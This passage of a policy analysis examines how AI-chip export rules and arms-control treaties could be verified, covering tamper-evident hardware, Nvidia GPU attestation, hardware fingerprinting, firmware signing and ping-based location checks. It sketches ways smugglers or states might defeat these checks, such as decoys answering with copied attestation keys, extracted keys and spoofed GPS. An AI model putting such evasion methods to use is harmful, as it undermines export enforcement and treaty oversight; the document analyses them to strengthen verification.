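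Neither case includes an allegation that a state laboratory helped to break smuggled chips, which is different from buying them, but nothing would prevent a laboratory from doing so. If a government found a reusable break and gave it to smugglers, F would fall to zero for them, and unlocking even a shipment of 500 chips would cost only $1,000 a chip. Smugglers and states therefore differ in degree, at least in technical ability, and an export mechanism aimed at China should not depend on China's laboratories refusing to help smugglers.

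A firmer difference between the two cases is the damage a successful attack does. BIS can tolerate discovering a break a year late, but a treaty partner that discovered one that late might find that the forbidden model already existed.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

No chip can resist a state's laboratories indefinitely, so Ansari proposes a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware, which prevents interference. For the two lower tiers, Ansari would settle for making evasion more expensive than compliance. For states, the hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace inspectors can find later by cutting open sample chips or noticing discrepancies in a register. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material through accounts, inspections and surveillance.

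The arithmetic of sampling is on Ansari's side. If inspectors choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

P = 1 − (1 − q × d)^k

where q is the share of chips that the state has altered, d is the chance that an examination reveals the alteration, and k is the number of chips examined. Suppose that a state has altered 800 of its 100,000 chips. If examinations always reveal tampering, inspectors need about 370 chips for a 95 per cent chance of catching the state. If examinations miss half of the altered chips, they need about 750. Cutting a chip open destroys it, so the larger sample would use up over $20 million worth of hardware at $30,000 a chip, which is tolerable for a treaty between great powers.

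The calculation assumes that inspectors can enter and pick any chip. In the Supermicro case, inspectors did get in, but the people under suspicion had prepared the room. A host state could do the same with far greater resources, and could also refuse entry. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot shut down a nuclear facility remotely. A treaty that relied on tamper-evident chips would have to settle inspectors' right of access in advance, including what happens if a state cancels an inspection at the last minute.

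Some attacks would also leave no sign of tampering. A laboratory that extracts a key by measuring power use may never need to open the chip. Another device could then use the key to impersonate the chip while the chip did something else. A backdoor added at the foundry leaves no sign of tampering either, because every chip in the run has it, so inspectors would have to compare the chips with a trusted copy of the design. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues want protection against both intrusive and non-intrusive attacks, potentially by states. Enclosures that keep measuring instruments away from the chip might provide some of that protection, but nobody has yet shown that one can withstand a state.

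An inspection may also come too late to stop the training. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and an inspector who found the evidence six months later would establish only that the state had cheated. The prospect of being caught therefore has to deter the state beforehand, which it can do only if the state expects a response that would hurt it. Other parties might cut off chip exports, impose sanctions or drop their own limits. If they would rather overlook a violation than lose the agreement, a broken seal would do little to deter the state. They would also need to agree that the seal proved a violation, since the host could blame a clumsy technician.

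Tamper evidence is of even less use once a chip has reached a smuggler's customer, because BIS cannot send inspectors into a Chinese data centre to check chips for tampering. It can examine chips in Malaysia before they disappear, or chips that police seize, but otherwise it depends on the chip ceasing to communicate or on the attack costing too much. An official with limited money for an export mechanism should therefore spend more of it on making attacks expensive, whereas a treaty with strong inspection rights can make more use of seals and samples.

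### Trust in the manufacturer

In export enforcement, BIS distrusts the company that holds the chips and relies on the company that designed them. Nvidia installs the keys, signs the firmware and can run the location checks, and it is subject to American law if it lies. Relying on the manufacturer has risks, because it makes money on every chip it sells, including the ones smugglers buy, and its own people may be involved. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case accuse a co-founder and board member of helping to deceive the firm's compliance staff. But BIS can fine a company, prosecute its employees and demand its records, so it does not need to treat the manufacturer as an opponent.

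Under a treaty, each side would doubt the holder, the manufacturer and the other governments. If a Chinese data centre were full of Nvidia chips, American officials would worry that the operator had tampered with them, and Chinese officials would worry that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, had built in a way to spy on the chips or turn them off. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, as Transformer reports, and Nvidia replied that they contain no kill switches or backdoors. Nvidia's denial cannot settle the matter for a government that suspects the company, even though ping-based location checks need neither feature.

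The United States would in turn be suspicious of chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. If Huawei alone controlled the keys and firmware, China could in principle have it release firmware that under-reported the work of chips in Chinese data centres. The United States could do the same with Nvidia's chips at home, so each government would in effect be checking its own compliance.

Treaty verification also has to guard against false accusations, which are barely a concern in export enforcement. Whoever controls a chip's signing key can fabricate a report of a violation, and a government looking for a reason to leave the agreement might want one. The host state and the verifier therefore need protection from each other. Neither should be able to change what the chips report without the other noticing, and both should be able to examine the design and test chips of their own choosing.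 An export-grade mechanism, by contrast, usually starts with one company putting a key into every chip, and everyone else has to trust that company's account of what the key can do.

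## Identifying the chip: attestation keys and secure firmware

BIS and a treaty inspector both need to know which chip sent a report before they can use it. Nvidia's current data-centre GPUs can already prove their identity as part of a set of features built to protect cloud customers, which Nvidia calls confidential computing. These features work only alongside similar protections in the server's main processor, usually from Intel or AMD.

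### How an Nvidia GPU proves its identity

Nvidia has published only outlines of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver, the software through which a server controls the GPU. An identity check involves six steps:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into tiny fuses in the chip. This device identity key is different in every chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
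2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the key, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Further certificates link this one to Nvidia's root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself and everyone else has to take on trust.
3. Whenever the GPU starts, permanent code in the chip begins a sequence in which each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The GPU also measures the firmware, which means computing its hash.
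4. The GPU mixes its fused secret with these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for it.
5. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU returns a report, signed with the attestation key, that contains the number, the firmware and driver versions, and 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier follows the certificates back to its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. From another Nvidia service it downloads the hashes that approved firmware should produce. If everything matches, the GPU passes.

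Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results the checking software returns, including the chip's identifier and model, whether its certificates lead back to Nvidia, and whether its debugging functions are switched on. None of the results gives the chip's location, its owner or the amount of work it has done.

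Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, when a system starts up. That suits a cloud customer about to upload data, but a chip that passed in January may be in another country by March. An export or treaty mechanism would therefore have to request new reports at intervals the owner cannot predict.

A genuine chip that nobody has tampered with can also fail attestation. Nvidia repairs some GPUs of the H100's generation by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warns that the repaired chips can fail attestation with certain driver versions. BIS could resolve such a case by asking Nvidia. A treaty party would have to persuade a rival government that a repair caused the failure, and the best evidence would again come from Nvidia.

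### The steps that depend on Nvidia

A verifier can choose a random number, check the arithmetic of a signature and compare two hashes without Nvidia's help. Nvidia supplies everything else: the keys, the certificates, the firmware, the approved hashes and the record of revoked certificates. Running the check on one's own computers does little to reduce this dependence. Intel offers customers a verifier they can install locally, but it still gets the approved hashes and certificate status from Nvidia.

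Nvidia's control over certificates, revocation and the approved firmware list is convenient for BIS, which has a single American company to deal with. Under a treaty, though, it would let Nvidia, or any government able to give Nvidia orders, falsify the results. Nvidia could issue a valid certificate for a key that no GPU contains, revoke the certificates of GPUs whose owners had done nothing wrong, or add an altered firmware release to the approved list. Treaty parties could at least detect later changes to the list and the revocation record by keeping their own dated copies. They would need inspectors who could match certificates to physical chips to rule out false certificates.

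### Copied keys

Every later check depends on identifying the chip, because the verifier receives location replies, totals of computing done and workload descriptions as messages signed with a chip's key.

A smuggler might copy the attestation key from a GPU in Singapore, leave a small computer there to answer location checks in its place, and send the GPU to China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) calls such a stand-in a decoy. Using a new random number for each check would not expose the decoy, because it can sign any number with the copied key. Its response times would also fit the claimed location, because the decoy is in Singapore. The verifier would not see two chips with the same identity either, because the smuggler would have no reason to let the GPU in China reply.

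Under a treaty, a decoy could also hide the use of a GPU that never moved, by falsely reporting that the GPU was idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the chip's private key as the main security issue for on-chip location reports.

The damage from a copied key depends on which key it is. Because the GPU derives its attestation key partly from its firmware, a firmware update replaces that key and makes an old copy useless. A copy of the fused identity key would work for the life of the chip, unless Nvidia found out and revoked the certificate. Stealing a key that Nvidia uses to sign certificates would do the most damage, because the thief could then create valid identities for any number of chips that don't exist.

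In October 2025, researchers with physical access used equipment costing less than $1,000 to defeat attestation on confidential-computing systems from Intel, AMD and Nvidia (The Hacker News, 2025). Hiring people with the necessary skill probably costs far more than the equipment, but a smuggling ring could afford both. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists software attacks, attempts to restore old firmware and basic physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's design addresses, but puts sophisticated physical attacks outside its scope. A treaty party cannot reasonably accept that limit, although a cloud customer can, because a large cloud company has little to gain from taking its own GPUs apart.

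### Recognising a GPU by its hardware

A verifier could avoid relying on a stored key if it could recognise the chip itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny physical differences between any two GPUs. In a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Tee and Happel tested whether software could use these differences as a fingerprint.

Their program makes the GPU's many processing units compete to repeatedly read a shared counter and increase it by one. The numbers each unit reads show the order in which the units reached the counter. This order differs slightly from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. A random number from the verifier, the seed, determines which part of each unit competes in each round and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. Before the sale, someone would run the program on every GPU with many seeds and store the results. After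 the sale, the verifier would send one of these seeds, compare the reply with the stored fingerprint and never use that seed again.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They stored eight of each set of ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. They matched single runs correctly 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised accuracy to 100 per cent. In another test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

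These are good results for a first attempt, but the sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5 per cent. At that rate, a verifier checking all 100,000 GPUs covered by a treaty would fail to match 1,500 of them each time. The test also always picked the closest match among 24 known GPUs. A real verifier would have to decide whether a reply was close enough to accept, including when it came from an unregistered device.

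The experiment also did not establish that fingerprints last. Tee and Happel say that further work must show whether a GPU keeps its fingerprint throughout its life, after transport and restarts, and at different temperatures. If ageing changed the fingerprint, an honest owner's GPU would eventually be mistaken for a different one.

The hardest question is whether a state could imitate a fingerprint. Tee and Happel did not test the method against an attacker, and they acknowledge that it is secure only if nobody can simulate the GPU accurately and quickly enough, or speed the program up. Speed is a serious problem for location checks because the program takes 2.9 seconds to run. An attacker who made it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, long enough for light to travel about 4,350 kilometres, almost the distance from Singapore to Beijing, and back. A verifier could time a quick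 signed reply separately, but a decoy could then answer the timing check and pass the fingerprint request to the real GPU elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose developing many fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker could not prepare for all of them.

The stored fingerprints would need protection too, because anyone with a copy could answer the checks in the GPU's place. A weekly check for five years would use up 260 seeds. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registration would occupy each GPU for about an hour and 40 minutes.

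Even so, fingerprints have one clear advantage for a treaty, because each side could register the same GPUs with its own secret seeds, without asking Nvidia for a key. At first, they might be most useful during on-site inspections, where inspectors could see which GPU was running the program instead of inferring its location from the timing.

Other fingerprints identify only the type of chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic that distinguish one GPU model from another but are the same for every chip of a given model. This could detect a cheaper chip presented as an H100, but not the replacement of one H100 with another.

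### Who may sign the firmware

The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so a smuggler cannot simply install a version without the location check. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some mechanisms may need only a firmware or driver change, so Nvidia could add them to chips it has already sold. One company's signing key is therefore enough for American enforcement, and having a single signer keeps the system simple.

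To a foreign government, the same arrangement means that a company under American law can change how its chips behave. Nvidia's control is not entirely direct, however. Gu and colleagues found that important parts of the firmware usually come bundled with the driver, so operators can examine a release and decline to install it. But a treaty verifier would probably insist on up-to-date firmware, because old releases may contain known flaws, and the host state could then no longer protect itself by refusing an update.

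On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts in claiming that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

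A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. But by 12 August the authorities had urged a range of Chinese firms to avoid the H20, especially for government work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports. Claims from unnamed experts are weak evidence of a backdoor, and Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. Still, the episode shows that a proposal for export enforcement can damage trust before anyone has built the mechanism.

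Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that such controls should never exist, and compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy extends the comparison to location checks, noting that an AT&T researcher found a flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994 that allowed unauthorised access, and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The precedent is a good argument against secret access and remote off switches, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a ping, which gives nobody control of the chip, although any added code may contain flaws.

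Nvidia's denial is also narrower than a treaty would require, because it covers only current firmware. Even if that firmware is harmless, whoever holds the signing key controls what later versions may do.

### Published code, reproducible builds and joint signing

Publishing the firmware's source code would let experts from both sides read it. They can read little of it now because Nvidia has released some drivers and attestation tools but keeps most of the relevant components closed. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million positions in the H100's control area with the chip's protections switched on. Only 1,042 still returned a value, but no public document explains what they all do, and the team called on Nvidia to explain them. Publishing the code would help answer such questions, but it would also help attackers look for flaws and would reveal some of Nvidia's trade secrets.

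Publishing firmware source code does not prove that a chip runs it, but reproducible builds would help engineers check. Building firmware often adds small differences, such as the date, so two people can get different files from the same source code. A reproducible build removes these differences, so American and Chinese engineers could each build the firmware, compute its hash and compare it with the hash in the GPU's signed report. They would still have to trust the permanent code and the circuits that produce the report.

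With joint signing, the chip would run new firmware only if both sides had signed it, so neither could change the firmware alone. But either side could also block an urgent security fix. Today's GPUs check firmware for Nvidia's signature using code that nobody can change, so full joint signing would require new chips. Nvidia could write firmware that required a second signature for later stages, but it could also sign another release without that requirement. The other side would find out only if it was checking the firmware hashes.

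| Remedy | What it would establish | What it would leave open | Use on existing GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published firmware | What the code is supposed to do | Whether the chips run it | Possible with Nvidia's cooperation |
| Reproducible builds | That the approved file came from the published code | Whether the hardware reports the hash truthfully | Possible with Nvidia's cooperation |
| Joint signing | That neither side changed the firmware alone | Flaws that both sides missed, and disputes over urgent fixes | Full version needs new chips |

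Treaty parties should start with published code and reproducible builds, because a government that signs firmware it cannot read has to rely on Nvidia's description of what the firmware does. Joint signing would then prevent unauthorised changes, which hash comparisons can only detect afterwards.

The parties might also want a second set of identity certificates that do not lead back to Nvidia. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic, is a partial precedent. It has additional slots for customers' own certificates, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But Nvidia does not support anyone else's attestation certificates for its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that help check a device's firmware (Nvidia 2026). A second certificate would let a treaty body enrol a chip under its own authority,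 but it would not stop Nvidia from changing the firmware.

### Replacing keys and algorithms

A weakness in the signature algorithm could compromise every chip, whereas a stolen key compromises only one. In the worst case, an attacker could calculate private keys from public ones without touching a chip, so defeating each additional chip would take almost no extra effort.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The announcement therefore does not show that the keys in AI chips are broken. Nvidia (2025) lists P-384 as an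 attestation algorithm in a specification for its network devices. P-384 belongs to the older kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether their findings affect it.

The announcement does show why long-lived keys must be replaceable. Both companies have brought forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They can do much of this through software updates, but a GPU with a permanent key might stay in service into the 2030s. Newer algorithms can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The attack affected no production systems, but if another scheme is broken, it might already be in millions of chips.

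Replacing a chip's identity key is easiest while the old signature algorithm is still secure. New firmware could create a key for a new algorithm, and the old key could sign a certificate for it. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, they can obtain certificates for their own keys, so inspectors have to enrol each chip in person. At five minutes a chip, enrolling 100,000 chips would take one inspector about four years of full-time work. A treaty should therefore set a date for changing algorithms in advance, rather than delay the change until there is proof that the old one has failed.

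No update can change a chip's permanent start-up code. If that code accepts only one kind of signature and attackers learn to forge it, they can write firmware that the chip will run. Designers could reduce this risk in new chips by requiring two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both.

Key replacement again raises the question of who has authority, because whoever can install a new key can give a chip a new identity. BIS can leave replacement to Nvidia and audit the records. Treaty parties would each need to approve the change and keep a record linking the old identity to the new one. Otherwise, a state could swap chips and attribute the new identity to a security upgrade.

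### Whether an export-grade identity is good enough

Treaty verification can use the same basic procedure as export enforcement, with a separate key in every chip, a fresh random number for each check and a signed report of the firmware. But a rival state cannot trust the result as BIS does, because it has no legal power over Nvidia and can tolerate far fewer copied keys.

With existing GPUs, a treaty body could use attestation to keep an inventory and to choose which chips to inspect, but it should not conclude from that evidence alone that a state isn't cheating. An official ordering a new export mechanism can improve on this by asking for spare certificate slots, reproducible firmware, and start-up code that supports joint signing and more than one algorithm. BIS may never need joint signing, but nobody can add it to the permanent code once the chips leave the factory.

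## Checking which country a chip is in

Once a verifier knows which chip is replying, it can time the reply. Delay-based location verification, another name for the ping-based checks in Huizenga's amendment, uses that time to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a landmark server. Cloud-computing researchers developed the idea to check where providers kept their customers' data. In 2024, Brass and Aarne applied it to smuggled chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

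### Timing a signed reply

The landmark puts the chip through the same signed exchange as an identity check, but times it. It starts a clock when it sends the random number and stops the clock when the signature arrives. If the signature is valid, the landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

d ≤ c × t / 2

where d is the distance from the landmark to the chip, t is the round-trip time and c is the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal travels out and back. Each millisecond on the clock therefore allows for another 150 km.

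A slow router, a roundabout cable or an owner who holds back the reply will increase t, which makes the chip look farther away than it is. The owner can't reduce t below the time light needs for the trip, and the chip can't reply early because it must receive the random number before signing it. A short t is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has copied its key, but a long t is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, since a poor connection could also cause it.

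Only the landmark's clock matters, so the verifier does not need to trust a clock on the chip. The time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, though. If signing took 4 milliseconds, it would add 600 km to the limit. The verifier could subtract an allowance for this, but only if it was sure that no chip could sign faster.

In an anonymous design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the server's main processor relays the messages because most GPUs cannot run the exchange on their own, but it must not be able to sign any itself. Each landmark sends about 20 pings and uses the fastest, which had the least interference, to calculate the chip's maximum distance. That distance defines a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where the circles from several landmarks overlap.

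Light travels more slowly in fibre-optic cable, at about 200 km per millisecond. A verifier who assumes that the whole route is fibre gets a tighter limit, 100 km for each millisecond of the round trip. To tighten the limit further, the landmarks in the design document ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in each region. These tighter limits assume an ordinary connection rather than following from physics alone, so someone with an unusually fast connection could make a chip look closer than it is.

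### A chip near Kuala Lumpur

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Juniewicz's trade figures make Malaysia an obvious place to check. A landmark near the city receives a valid reply from the chip in 5 milliseconds, so the chip is within 750 km of the landmark if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or 500 km if it travelled through fibre.

Either limit rules out China. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur. China also holds reefs in the disputed Spratly Islands, about 1,400 km away, but a reply within 9 milliseconds would rule out even those. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to reply.

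The same reply does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore, much of Sumatra and part of southern Thailand are also within 750 km of Kuala Lumpur. Myanmar, which is under a US arms embargo, begins a little over 800 km away, so a reply in 6 milliseconds would rule out China but not Myanmar. The verifier has to know which countries are forbidden before it can decide how fast a reply must be.

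More landmarks would narrow the area, but CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Many of Malaysia's data centres are in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, and pings could not reliably show which side a chip is on. This hardly matters for keeping chips out of China, but it would matter under an agreement that Malaysia had joined and Singapore had not.

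### Tests of the method

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with published ping times between data centres, using the example of a Japanese company that buys a chip when the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka at the speed of light in fibre. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 4,848 km. They concluded that the first chip was very unlikely to be in China and that the second needed investigating.

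The first chip passes by less than 30 km, because China's nearest territory to Osaka, in Jilin province, is about 960 km away. If the calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,400 km, and the chip in Tokyo would wrongly fail.

Based on some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that honest chips might fail the vacuum-speed test in more than half of cases, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. They found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is roughly nine times as far from Seoul.

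Better landmark networks locate computers more accurately. The design document cites a 2022 study by Kohls and Diaz that located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and later work by Sheng and colleagues that came close to this accuracy in the United States using 450. Neither study used AI chips. The only reported trial that did is a demonstration on Nvidia H100s, which Dorsey and Transformer both mention. According to Transformer, the landmarks ran on rented Google Cloud servers. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in a location check without new hardware. Neither account gives an error rate, so we don't know how often chips in their declared locations would fail the check across thousands of data centres.

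The landmarks are cheap. Brass and Aarne expected several dozen to be enough for the world and put the cost at under $1 million, including several years of maintenance. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the highest annual figure is about the price of 400 H100s, though it excludes the cost of investigators to follow up each suspicious reading.

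### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company will require foreign neoclouds to use, is the closest thing to a location check in commercial use. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes it as hardware-level tracking, but Nvidia's own introduction describes software that customers install on their servers. The software reads each GPU's power use, temperature, errors and activity and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. The GPU also goes through Nvidia's attestation check once a day or on demand.

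Nvidia's introduction does not explain how the tool would establish a location. It lets customers view their GPUs by zone, including groups of servers enrolled at the same site, but this seems closer to listing recorded locations than measuring them. However, a December 2025 Reuters report, carried by The Standard as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, says that Nvidia had privately demonstrated an optional feature that could indicate which country a chip was in. The feature measures network delay and does not use GPS, according to The Decoder.

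An official who plans to rely on Fleet Intelligence should therefore ask Nvidia whether the location in an audit report comes from timed replies or from the customer. If it comes from timed replies, the official also needs to know where the landmarks are and what delay counts as a pass.

The tool's signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. They do not cover Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, although both chips appear in the American smuggling cases. Hopper's hardware is not the obstacle, since the H100 can sign attestations and has already been used in a location demonstration.

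Fleet Intelligence already covers 100,000 or more GPUs, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for its new requirement.

### GPS, stock lists and inspections

GPS is an alternative that can be accurate to within a few metres, but its signals are weak inside data centres, and the chip would have to report its position from signals that someone else can fake. IAPS cites one group of researchers who built equipment to fake them for about $200, and another who used false signals to steer a yacht off course.

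CSET's September 2026 report compared GPS and pings with methods based on the networks a chip connects to, inventory tools, and inspections in person, by video and by mail. The criteria were whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the report's co-author Jacob Feldgoise. The other methods all fell short on security.

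| Method | What the verifier gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | A position, often to within metres | Poor reception indoors; easy to fake |
| Inventory tool | A list of enrolled chips | Depends on what the owner enrols and reports |
| Video inspection | A view of the racks without travel | The owner can stage the scene |
| Physical inspection | Direct examination of the chips | Slow and expensive to repeat |
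| Ping | A maximum distance, as often as needed | Works only while the chip is running and connected |

CSET compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports using pings first, although CSET had no results from a large working system to draw on because nobody has run one. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial".

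CSET expects pings to generate leads for BIS to follow up, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost to smugglers would deter. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also recommends starting with pings and following up with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong, but warns that owners could use AI to fake the video.

CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, then have BIS impose the best ones after a trial period. It also wants a single body to track where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. A BIS-certified third party would run the landmarks, because a manufacturer would have a conflict of interest.

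Treaty parties could each run their own landmarks. A government that owns a landmark can calculate the limit without trusting the other side's servers, though it would still depend on the chip's key. But landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips, so some might have to be on the host state's territory, and IAPS points out that servers within an adversary's reach are easier to take over. The design document proposes a calculation that stays accurate when a minority of landmarks report false times, but that helps little if the host controls most of them.

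Avellar suggests that export enforcement could be a trial for later AI agreements. This is sensible for ping-based location checks, because years of readings from ordinary data centres would show how often chips fail the check when they are where their owners say they are. Both export enforcement and treaty verification need that failure rate.

### Objections from industry and critics

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)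 adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster has a stake in the argument, but he used to design chips, and other evidence supports him. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already had much of the necessary technology. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that the firmware update would not take much work. It is therefore hard to defend calling location verification infeasible, but still fair to call it untested, because even with a working update, no one would know how many false alarms to expect.

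Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking system would give attackers a new target, and that users could easily send pings through proxy servers or switch them off. Hoefer is right that a list of where the world's AI chips are would be worth stealing. The point about proxies is mistaken, because a proxy without the chip's key has to forward the message to the chip, and the added delay makes the chip look farther away. Users can switch the pings off, but the chip's failure to respond is then a warning sign.

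Supporters of the Act reply that a ping reveals very little. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that it would show nothing about how a customer was using a chip and would not even give the chip's exact location. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, goes too far in defending the Act by repeating the mistaken claim that it bans kill switches.

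Some data centres, including military and high-security ones, keep their machines off the internet, so no outside landmark can reach them. Huizenga's version of the Act would let such sites rely on periodic audits. That is reasonable if there are few such sites and auditors can arrive unannounced. But if going offline became an easy way to avoid pings, smugglers' customers would claim to need it too.

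Hoefer also objects that a chip's country does not reveal its user, which is the problem behind the remote-access rule. This objection has the least satisfactory answer. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed is an example. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts New York Times reporting that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly created Singaporean company. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

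Investigators have not yet established whether Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company, or how many of its chips went to China. Pings might have exposed any that did, but they would have passed every chip that stayed in South-East Asia, whoever was using it. Supporters of location checks reply that other rules have to deal with users. That is true, but it concedes that location checks don't, and they would leave the same gap in a treaty.

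### Missing landmarks, slow links and silent chips

A chip can fail a check because the nearest landmark is in the wrong place. A landmark can clear a chip of being in a forbidden country only if

k × x < r

where x is the true distance from the landmark to the chip, r is the distance from the landmark to the nearest forbidden territory, and k is the number of times by which the measured limit exceeds the true distance. At the speed of light in a vacuum, k is at least 1.5 for a signal in fibre, and detours increase it. In the Tokyo example it was about 3.5.

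With that value, the landmark in Kuala Lumpur could clear chips up to about 400 km away, even if the Spratly reefs are counted as Chinese territory. The one in Osaka could clear chips only up to about 270 km away, so it could not cover Tokyo, which is 400 km away. A landmark in Bangkok could never clear a chip in Kuala Lumpur, however good the connection, because the Chinese border is closer to Bangkok than Kuala Lumpur is. Malaysia, Japan and South Korea therefore need landmarks near their main data centres, while a few might serve all of South America.

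Congestion is easier to handle because it is temporary. In the design document, the system compares readings over hours or days and flags a chip only if they remain suspicious. A permanently roundabout route needs a different remedy, such as a landmark on the same local network as the chip. Under a treaty, the host state may also control the country's main networks. It could slow down every reply and blame the cables, and the verifier could not tell from the readings alone whether it was lying.

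A missing reply is the hardest failure to interpret. A chip may fail to reply because it is in a crate or a warehouse, is broken or switched off, or is behind a firewall that blocks the ping, as firewalls normally do unless the owner changes the settings. It may also be running in Shenzhen with its network connection to the landmarks cut. The design document would require owners to report when they resell or retire a chip, which would explain some missing replies, but someone has to check the rest in person.

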